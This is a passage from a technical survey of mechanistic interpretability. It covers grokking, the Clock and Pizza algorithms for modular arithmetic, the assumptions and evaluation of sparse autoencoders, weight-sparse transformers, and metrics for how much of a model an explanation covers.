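The standard example of an unexpected algorithm comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but it began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

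People usually add by carrying digits. The network instead places each number on a circle and adds angles. Addition modulo 5 is small enough to follow by hand. Each step round the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

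sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 3 + 4 these give −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the angle that represents 2. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(2π(a+b−c)/5), which is largest when c matches the sum.

| Answer c | a + b − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 |

The answer 2 wins, and 7 does leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

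With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are very close together. If each number sits one small step from the next, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise could erase the difference. The network therefore uses several circles. Each circle places consecutive numbers a different number of steps apart, called its frequency. The network in the paper relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

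Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. They applied it to the table of weights that turns each input number into activations. The transform can rewrite any list exactly, so using it does not presuppose that waves are important to the network. They did assume that the table would look simple when written as waves. A table of random numbers would have given similar amounts of all 56 frequencies, and a result like that would have counted against the assumption. This table had substantial amounts of only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five.

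In further checks, a weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with that sum reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10^-7 to 4.7 × 10^-8, so the sum did the task slightly better than the network did.

Sharkey and colleagues describe the network's strategy as one that researchers understood only in retrospect. Bushnaq, who thought poorly of most published reverse engineering, named this network as the one case where the researchers probably had it right. But he also agreed that people have managed to identify only things they already knew, and trigonometric identities are very well known. This case shows that researchers can find a familiar algorithm where they did not expect it. It gives little evidence about whether they could recognise an algorithm that no person has ever written down, which would be harder.

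### How later studies changed the account

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the angle-adding algorithm the Clock and described a rival, the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it, and works out the answer from that point's direction. Its score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(2π(a−b)/10)|, again for addition modulo 5. For 3 + 4 the factor is 0.81, so 2 still has the highest score, 0.81. The pairs 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 also give 2, but the Pizza's scores for that answer are 1 and 0.31, while the Clock's score is 1 for all three pairs. Researchers can therefore distinguish the algorithms by checking whether the network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are.

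Zhong and colleagues trained a network like Nanda's but with fixed attention, so it could not easily multiply its inputs together. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the Clock formula could easily have accepted the 75% fit and attributed the rest to noise.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later examined the trained networks that Zhong's team had published, looking at whole groups of neurons with the same frequency. Both networks had the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts, and in both the activations depended on the distance between the inputs. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their conclusion assumes that each first-layer neuron adds one wave in a to one wave in b, an assumption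 about form that they state and test.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, had already proposed a single description that covers both algorithms. It draws on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, the neurons of each frequency similarly narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. The groups are approximate because a prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by.

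These may be three algorithms or three descriptions of one, depending partly on how much detail an explanation should include, as with the many readings of the XOR network. The researchers agree on much of the computation. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which the learned solution forms a circle, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports waves and trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. They disagree about the middle of the computation. Nanda and colleagues had fitted neurons with products of waves, but McCracken and colleagues found that sums of waves fit the first layer better.

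The success with addition also led researchers to expect similar results in other networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the idea to networks that learn other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then found a different kind of circuit in networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions.

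Multiplication is an even clearer case. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, wrote that they assumed an algorithm based on trigonometric identities because their network had attention. They reported that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies, while networks trained to add use only a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that Furuta and colleagues had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. Multiplication becomes addition on a circle only when the numbers are listed in this order. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their positions in the list, counting from 0, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. Since the list repeats after four entries, position 5 is the same as position 1, which holds 2, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

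Nguyen trained a network to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it in both orders. None of its 512 neurons had more than 85% of its energy at one frequency in the ordinary order, but 496 did in the new order, where the input table also had four clear peaks. His evidence consists of these patterns and includes no ablations. He found the mechanism in about 80% of training runs.

The earlier result satisfied half of the weaker requirement. The flat spectrum was a sign that the assumption had failed, but researchers took it as a fact about the network. Nguyen's correction depended on knowing what the network had learned to do, because he used that knowledge to choose the order. An auditor who finds a flat spectrum in part of a language model can't choose the order this way if she doesn't know what that part does.

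Language models represent months on a circle with twelve positions and weekdays on a circle with seven. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that researchers expected a model to add months and weekdays using these circles, but that it used its general machinery for decimal addition.

### Methods that start from a hypothesis

Some methods cannot run until a researcher assumes which concepts a network might represent. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a network's activations. To look for "the sentence is about a woman", she collects thousands of sentences, labels each one yes or no, and checks whether the probe can predict the labels. Sharkey and colleagues note that this can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for and had defined well enough to label. In the 2023 debate, Segerie gave the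 example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Researchers worked out when it had learned concepts that people use, such as whether a player can take the queen, but they did not find any new concepts that way.

A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the concept, so the researcher still has to intervene.

Causal abstraction uses interventions to test a hypothesis about the algorithm a network runs. The researcher writes a candidate algorithm with named intermediate results, matches each result to a place in the network, and checks that replacing a result in the algorithm has the same effect as replacing the activations at the matching place. Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 5, and she hypothesizes that it first computes S, the sum of the first two modulo 5. For the input (3, 4, 1), S is 2 and the answer is 3. For (1, 0, 2), S is 1. If she copies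 the activations at the place matched to S from the second run into the first, the network should add the new S, 1, to the first input's third number, 1, and answer 2. If this works for nearly every pair of inputs, she has good evidence that the place holds S.

If the network adds the last two numbers first, she may find no place that passes the test. She then knows that her hypothesis is wrong, but has little idea what to propose next. Even if a place passes, she may not learn which algorithm the network uses. A network could obtain S from a memorised table or by adding angles, and both would pass. She could therefore confirm this step and still miss the trigonometric method that made Nanda's network interesting.

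Most versions also assume something about the form in which the network stores the intermediate result S. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for S within a linear subspace, which is a set of directions in the activations. If the network stores S in a curved arrangement, the search can fail even though the proposed algorithm is right.

Assumptions about content can be less explicit. Researchers looking for circuits usually start by choosing a task, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people define these tasks, so the network may not divide its work in the same way. The names people give to features can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the texts that most strongly activated particular directions in BERT, an early language model. The annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending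 on which dataset the texts came from.

Hypothesis-driven methods are still useful to an auditor. If she already worries that a loan model uses gender, a probe followed by an intervention is a sensible way to check. But it can't satisfy the third requirement, which is about problems she hasn't thought of.

### Reading assumptions off the sparse autoencoder's formula

Sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts, which is much of their appeal. They do make assumptions about form, and most of these are visible in the formula. Let x be the activations of one layer on one input. In a standard version, leaving out some constants, the autoencoder computes

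f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

and training adjusts E, b and D to minimise, on average over a large set of inputs,

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The m columns of D are the dictionary's entries. Each is a direction of length 1, and there are usually many more entries than neurons. The numbers f₁ to fₘ measure how strongly each entry is active. The squared term measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from x. The other term adds a penalty for every active entry, weighted by λ, which the researcher sets. Newer versions often replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many entries may be active at once.

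The product Df is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength, so the method assumes that features are directions, that they combine by addition, and that a feature's strength changes only the length of its vector. Since x comes from one layer, a feature spread over several layers will appear only in fragments, though a variant called a crosscoder can take in many layers together. The squared error weights all directions equally, so it penalizes missing a small activation that decides the output less than missing a large one that has no effect. Averaging over the training data makes the dictionary depend on that data. Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good entries for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats had them.

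The formula also contains none of the network's weights. Sharkey and colleagues object that a dictionary describes what goes into and comes out of the network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves, which need further analysis. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead, and its developers claim it assumes less.

The penalty on active entries builds in an assumption of sparsity, and it can produce entries that the network does not have. Suppose a network represents "red" and "wheel" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present. For a red wheel, a dictionary with one entry for each direction has a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has a third entry that points halfway between the two, that entry alone can reconstruct a red wheel exactly, with a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. When red wheels are common and the dictionary has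 room, training will favour the third entry, even though the network treats colour and shape separately. The lower penalty also depends on the "wheel" entry staying off whenever the wheel is red, so an auditor who relied on that entry to find wheels would miss every red one.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error can reveal that something is wrong, but not which assumption failed. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that much of this error is predictable from the original activations, which suggests that the dictionaries are missing something structured. The sparsity penalty also pushes every dictionary towards sparsity, so a sparse result is no evidence that the network's own features are sparse.

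### Evidence against the assumptions

Some features need more than one direction. The circles for weekdays and for modular addition take two dimensions each, and their structure lies in the order of the points. For a point on a circle of radius 1, a single entry that points straight at it gives an exact reconstruction with a sparsity penalty of λ, and any exact combination of other entries has a larger penalty. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend towards seven entries for the seven weekdays, and no entry will record that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. In Nanda's network, the same process could turn each circle into 113 separate points and hide the rotation that performs the addition.

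Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have refuted the claim that every feature is a single direction. They also cite work showing that some models have concepts that are not linear, even under a broader definition that allows for circles. The claim that some concepts are linear has much stronger support, since simple linear probes often work and adding a direction to a model's activations often changes its behaviour in the way researchers expect.

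Dictionaries also change with choices that have nothing to do with the network. As researchers enlarge a dictionary, one entry may split into several narrower ones, and in the extreme each piece of data could have its own entry. Splitting may not be a fault, since a coarse and a fine map can both be accurate. Changes with the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights, are harder to justify. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data and different seeds, and only about 30% of the entries matched. Autoencoders with the penalty in the formula above were more stable than those with a fixed limit on active entries. The seed should make little difference if a dictionary lists the network's own parts, so it is safer to read each dictionary as one usable way to divide up the activations.

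The most awkward evidence is that sparse autoencoder entries get similar scores whether they come from trained networks or from networks that have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues, also in 2025, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and scored the entries with a common automated procedure, in which a language model writes a description of each entry from examples and then tries to predict where else it will fire.

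An autoencoder can find interpretable entries in a random network because the text that goes into the network is not random. If a word always produces roughly the same activations, the autoencoder can devote an entry to it, and "fires on the word *river*" is then a correct description of the text rather than of anything the network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues cite earlier warnings of this sort. In work from 2014, arbitrary directions in a network's activations also produced plausible explanations. In a 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods for showing which parts of a picture mattered gave results that did not depend on the model.

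A random-network control takes little work and is worth requiring. The researcher keeps the architecture and the data, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and runs the whole method again. Only what the trained network adds beyond this control counts as evidence of learning. The modular-addition result should pass easily, because in a table of random numbers the size of Nanda's, the 56 frequencies would differ in strength by only a few per cent, with no peaks. If the control scores about as well as the trained network, the score cannot distinguish learned features from patterns in the input. The trained network's features could still be real, but the researcher would need other evidence, such as interventions, to show it.

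### Testing a method on a planted algorithm

For most networks, researchers can't check a method's findings against the correct answer because nobody knows it. To test a method, they can build a network that contains a known algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A compiler can turn a short program directly into weights, or researchers can train a network in the usual way but also penalize it when chosen parts don't respond to swapped activations as the program's variables would.

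Someone then runs the method without looking at the program and compares the result with the program. If the planted circuit has ten connections and the method reports twelve, of which eight are right, it has found 80% of the circuit, and a third of the connections it reported are wrong. Conmy and colleagues tested their automatic circuit-finding tool on a simple model with a known algorithm.

The weakness of these networks is that their design often matches what a method assumes. A compiler typically gives every variable its own dimensions, with no superposition and no leftovers from training, so a method that assumes separate linear features will find them. The added penalty puts each variable where the designer chose, which suits methods that look for variables in particular places. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition contain sparse features along fixed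 directions, which a sparse autoencoder also assumes. A good result on any of these networks shows that a method works when its assumptions are true, but an auditor still needs to know whether they are true of her network.

Networks that learn an algorithm by ordinary training avoid this problem, but the correct explanation of how they work is less certain. The adding network is the best understood of them, and researchers were still arguing about its middle steps more than two years after Nanda's paper.

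It would be more useful to plant algorithms that break one assumption at a time. One network could store a variable, such as the day of the week, on a circle. Another could keep a variable active on nearly every input, and a third could split a variable between two layers. The people who run the method should not know which network is which. A method can be worth using even if it fails on some of them. A researcher who sees a large error on the circle knows to distrust the method there, but she gets no warning if it returns seven well-scored entries, one for each day.

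## Checking that a method works on standard networks

Olah's fourth requirement is that researchers can apply a method to standard, widely used networks. A method that recovers every planted algorithm may still fail on the network an auditor has to examine. Companies deploy language models trained in the ordinary way, for performance, and the unforeseen problems that worried Olah would be in those models.

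In the text that Bergal and Beckstead published, Olah makes an exception for networks engineered to be interpretable, provided they perform as well as ordinary ones and are as easy to train. He does not explain these two conditions, but they make sense if developers choose networks by quality and price. Developers could replace an ordinary model with an interpretable one that worked as well and cost no more, but if it were worse or more expensive, they would keep the ordinary one, and the auditor would have explained a network that nobody deployed.

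A judge can check the requirement in four steps:

1. Compare the network's architecture with a widely used one and list every change.
2. Compare the training, including the data and the objective.
3. If either differs, compare performance at equal training compute. A network that does as well as an ordinary one qualifies under the exception.
4. If it does worse, ask for a measured bridge, meaning experiments that connect the explanation to a particular ordinary network.

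### Changing the arithmetic inside a layer

Some researchers have tried to make networks easier to read by changing the activation function, which a layer applies to its weighted sums. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), one such function from 2022, the Softmax Linear Unit, increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text. A large activation suppresses the smaller ones beside it, so the network gains less from spreading a feature thinly over many neurons. For example, if two neurons receive 4 and 1, they output about 3.8 and 0.05.

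A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying an activation function. If the sums are 2a + b and a − b, the output is 2a² − ab − b², and we can read the effect of every pair of inputs from the weights. With a ReLU, we would first have to know which sums are positive on a given input.

Olah warned in 2021 that making single operations easier to understand would not necessarily make circuits easier to understand, because most of a network's complexity comes from composing many operations. Two consecutive bilinear layers can produce terms with four factors, and ten can produce terms with 1,024. Neither design has replaced ordinary layers. Researchers were still using GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 as test cases in 2026, and those models use neither design. Qwen2.5 does multiply two sums, but it passes one of them through a nonlinear function first, so the simple expansion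 no longer holds.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made a more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. A neuron with only a few connections is easier to trace. The constraint also makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, because each extra neuron uses some of the few available connections.

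Training starts with all the weights available. After each update, the training program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, it keeps a shrinking share of the weights, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by other language models.

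They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark. Their pruning program gives each node a switch. A node is a single neuron or a similarly small part of an attention layer or of the residual stream, the running total that layers read from and add to. A switched-off node outputs its average value over the training text, as in mean ablation. The program adjusts the switches to reduce task error and the number of nodes left on, and stops at the smallest set it can find with a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

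The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted the training text equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired the model's performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

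The circuit for closing nested lists led to a testable prediction. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head classifies the list as nested when that average is high. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did, even without pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

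These examples are probably easier than most. The researchers chose three tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. They doubted that anyone could trace the nested-list circuit without examples of the task, because its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. An auditor looking for an unknown algorithm would have no such examples.

The sparse models fail the test of performance at equal compute, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

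Much of this inefficiency comes from how chips are built. A modern graphics processor gets most of its speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros scattered through a block. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the more flexible units that could skip the zeros manage about 60 trillion. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse networks of this kind can't become as efficient as ordinary ones. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The exception therefore doesn't apply, and the case for these models depends on what researchers can learn from them about ordinary ones.

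### From the pruned circuit back to the sparse model

A circuit found in a sparse model has to describe that model before we can use it to learn about a dense one. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. On one of the three tasks, the difference was smaller and appeared in only two of the sparse models.

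He then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, which was to predict "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same phrase with a man's name. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense rule, so the program must have assembled the circuit by choosing what to remove.

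Another of his tests used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. The original model did not rely on that shortcut, since it was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that used the shortcut and got those sentences wrong.

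Drori criticizes the pruning and takes no position on sparse training itself. His results apply less directly to OpenAI's circuits than to his own, because he set removed nodes to zero and OpenAI's team set them to their average values. He switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the full standard of causal scrubbing.

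### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one they had already trained. They trained the sparse model together with a set of "bridges", one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

Training rewards the bridges for accurate translation. It also runs hybrids, in which one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the activations, and the other model finishes. The hybrid's predictions should match the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight places where the two models could alternate, which allows 256 mixtures, but training covers only hybrids that switch once.

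To test a bridge, the researchers picked a node in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, set the node to its value for a single mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a node that records whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's output moved in the expected direction, but less steeply.

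These tests show that the translated changes affect the dense model as predicted. They cover only two hand-picked nodes and one small dense model. They also do not show whether the dense model determines the type of quotation mark by the same steps as the sparse one.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason to check the intermediate steps. A cross-layer transcoder is a sparse substitute trained to imitate a network's layers, and each of its parts can write to several later layers. In a toy network with a known algorithm, such substitutes could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's behaviour. If the network goes from P to Q to R, the substitute may go straight from P to R. Changing Q would then affect the network's answer but not the substitute's. Bridges make such shortcuts less likely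 because the two models have to agree at every layer, but they do not rule out shortcuts within a layer.

### A method for MLP layers meets attention

A method can also work on one part of a standard network and fail on another. Transcoders, for example, were designed for MLP layers, which process each word position separately with fixed weights. An attention head also draws on other positions, by amounts that depend on the text. The head computes a list of numbers called a query for the receiving position, and another list called a key for each position it could read from. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds the results to get a score for that position. The relative sizes of the scores determine how much the head takes from each position.

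If ten features contribute to the query and ten to the key, the attention score is a sum of 100 products, and any of them may matter. One feature's influence on another therefore changes from sentence to sentence, even though the weights stay the same.

Researchers who trace influence between transcoder features usually avoid this problem by holding the attention pattern fixed. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", their graph can show that "large" contributed to the answer "small", but not why the attention heads attended to "large". Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that more than forty attention heads were needed to account for 80% of that influence in GPT-2.

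Attention holds about a third of the weights in each of GPT-2's blocks, so a method that handles only MLP layers leaves out a large part of the model. It may also miss the part that matters, since attention heads find "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. Some versions of parameter decomposition cover both kinds of layer.

### Making a trained model sparser

Draye and colleagues changed the attention layers instead of the method. They added a gate to every link between two positions in trained models, then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links with a loss target of 3.50, compared with an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44% with a target of 2.29, compared with an original loss of 2.25. A rise of 0.04 means the model gives the correct next token about 4% less probability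 on average.

Circuits also shrank. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original. In the example about "large", 5 heads were enough.

This is much closer to Olah's exception than the weight-sparse models are, because the extra training starts from an existing model and reduces performance only slightly. Developers could plausibly deploy the result. But the researchers trained GPT-2 on sequences of only 64 tokens and OLMo on 512, so longer texts may need more links. The MLP layers are also as hard to interpret as before. An auditor who uses the sparse copy to judge the original model also needs a bridge between the two.

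Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original weights by approximating a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B connects to only a few inputs and outputs, so its connections are easy to list. An algorithm chooses the entries of A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of the model's activations. The method also works on attention. It doesn't require training a new network, and it used less than 1% as much data as equally accurate transcoders and other trained substitutes.

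On single matrices, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, the method generally produced circuits with fewer connections than competing methods did. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once, the small errors accumulated, and they had to adjust the remaining entries by training on next-word prediction. This training does not require each replacement AB to stay close to the original matrix W, so a judge should ask for the difference between them both before and after the adjustment.

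### Whether the lessons transfer

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that models built for study are useful even if the technique for building them never scales to the largest models. He expects them to reveal recurring patterns that researchers could look for elsewhere, and he thinks people would learn from an interpretable GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He grants that working with new models makes comparison with earlier circuits harder, but guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

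The failure on long lists is the best evidence for his view, because researchers predicted it from a sparse model and then found it in dense ones. The evidence would be stronger if they had ruled out other causes, since a dense model could fail on long lists without averaging anything. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with mostly the same tokens. The overlap is about as large as it is between two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weaker evidence, because some tokens, such as unusual variable names, are hard for any algorithm to predict.

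An experiment by Draye and colleagues suggests that specially trained models may learn to do a task differently from ordinary ones. They trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention links. Both got the sums right. The penalised model first attended to the digits it had to add, and then to the carry only when there was one. The ordinary model spread its attention over all the positions. A clear account of addition based only on the penalised model might therefore be wrong for the ordinary one.

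Different attention patterns do not prove that two networks use different algorithms. A single description may cover both, as it did for the Clock and the Pizza. A motif such as "average a signal, then apply a threshold" could transfer to another network even if none of the individual connections did.

Methods may transfer less well than motifs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain single weights in both kinds of model. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". They accepted a rule only if restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule also worked on new text.

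| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, so even the 15% is only a partial explanation. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training text. It suggests that the method works because of sparsity and is of little use on a standard network unless someone first finds better units than raw weights.

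Ordinary networks may be easier to interpret than the case for special ones assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse as the units sparse autoencoders provide, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. Researchers therefore have to compare a special network with the best available analysis of an ordinary one, not just with raw weights.

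Researchers should test a bridge between the special network and an ordinary model with at least three experiments. In the first, they use the special network to predict a failure in a named ordinary model before testing it, then compare the model's failure rate on those inputs with its rate on similar inputs where they expect no failure. In the second, they change the same intermediate step in both models and check that the effects match. They should pick the steps at random and include changes of equal size in random directions as a control. In the third, they build hybrids that switch between the models several times, a kind not used to train the bridge, and measure how much worse the hybrids' predictions are than the ordinary model's.

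Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by building a bridge for a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Like a probe, this bridge would help an auditor only with dangers she already suspects.

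## Measuring how much of a model is explained

Once a method works on a standard network, a judge can ask how much of that network it explains. Olah's fifth requirement is only a plausible path to full understanding, but nobody can tell whether a method is making progress without measuring how much it explains so far. Researchers use at least five measures, which can give very different results. One experiment on GPT-4 scored 98% on one measure and about 10% on another.

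### Counting the parts

The simplest measure is the fraction of a model's parts that have been explained. In the text that Bergal and Beckstead published, Olah estimated this at about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons. The result depends a good deal on which parts are counted. InceptionV1's curve circuit contains roughly 50,000 of the model's several million parameters, or around 1%, but its ten curve detectors are well under 1% of the neurons.

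Counting the explained parts of a model gives every part the same weight, and researchers tend to start with the easy ones. If they have explained 300 neurons out of 1,000, and most of those detect edges and curves, the remaining 700 may take far more than twice as much work. A count also needs a rule for when a neuron is explained. Without one, someone could count the "wheel/female/tree" neuron as explained after recognising only wheels, one of the three things it responds to.

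With language models, researchers often count the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead of neurons. This total is arbitrary, because the researchers choose the dictionary's size, and some of the entries may do nothing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, mention a dictionary of 34 million entries in which only 12 million were alive, meaning that they had fired at least once in the last 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A claim to have labelled 90% of the entries therefore describes only the dictionary, and the network may contain a great deal that the dictionary lacks.

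### Reconstructing the activations

To find out what a dictionary lacks, researchers compare its reconstruction x̂ with the real activations x. They divide the squared error by the error of a trivial guess, which always predicts the average activations x̄:

normalised error = average of |x − x̂|² ÷ average of |x − x̄|²

variance reconstructed = 1 − normalised error

A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and the trivial guess scores zero.

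Squared error, as in the autoencoder's training, gives more weight to large activations whether or not the network relies on them. Suppose a layer has two directions, one with a variance of 99 and no effect on the output, and the other with a variance of 1 that determines whether the model answers yes or no. A dictionary that captures only the first direction reconstructs 99% of the variance but none of the information that determines the answer.

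A researcher can also get a good score by using a bigger dictionary, which at the extreme could have a separate entry for every input. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the errors of dictionaries of different sizes, because a larger one reaches a low error more easily.

### Putting the substitute into the model

A more relevant test is to put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how well the network still works. For a language model, the measure is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over a lot of text. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.4 to about 9%.

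The usual score is the loss recovered, as in causal scrubbing, but with the removal of the part as the baseline:

loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the substitute) ÷ (loss with the part removed − loss of the full model)

In an invented example, the full model has a loss of 2.0. Removing a layer's activations raises the loss to 10.0, and replacing them with the substitute gives 2.4. The substitute therefore recovers 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%.

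This score is high mostly because removing the layer raised the loss to 10.0. That is about the loss from guessing at random among 22,000 tokens, so almost any substitute would improve on it. If the researcher had removed the layer more gently, for example by setting it to its average, the loss might have risen only to 4.0. The same substitute would then have recovered 1.6 of 2.0 points, or 80%.

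Gao and colleagues make this objection to zero ablation of the residual stream, which wrecks the model so thoroughly that a very poor substitute still gets a high score. They suggest asking how much training it would take to produce a model as bad as the one with the substitute:

pretraining compute recovered = compute needed to reach the substitute's loss ÷ compute used to train the full model

If every tenfold cut in training compute multiplies the loss by 1.2 in the invented example, the first tenth of the compute brings the loss down to 2.4, and the other nine tenths lower it from 2.4 to 2.0. The share recovered is then (2.0 ÷ substitute's loss) raised to the power 12.6, which gives the following invented values.

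| Loss with the substitute | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.88 | 89% | 1% |
| 2.40 | 95% | 10% |
| 2.20 | 97.5% | 30% |
| 2.04 | 99.5% | 78% |

Differences that look trivial in the middle column correspond to large differences in the right-hand column. Real curves have other slopes, but each further reduction in a language model's loss generally takes more compute than the last.

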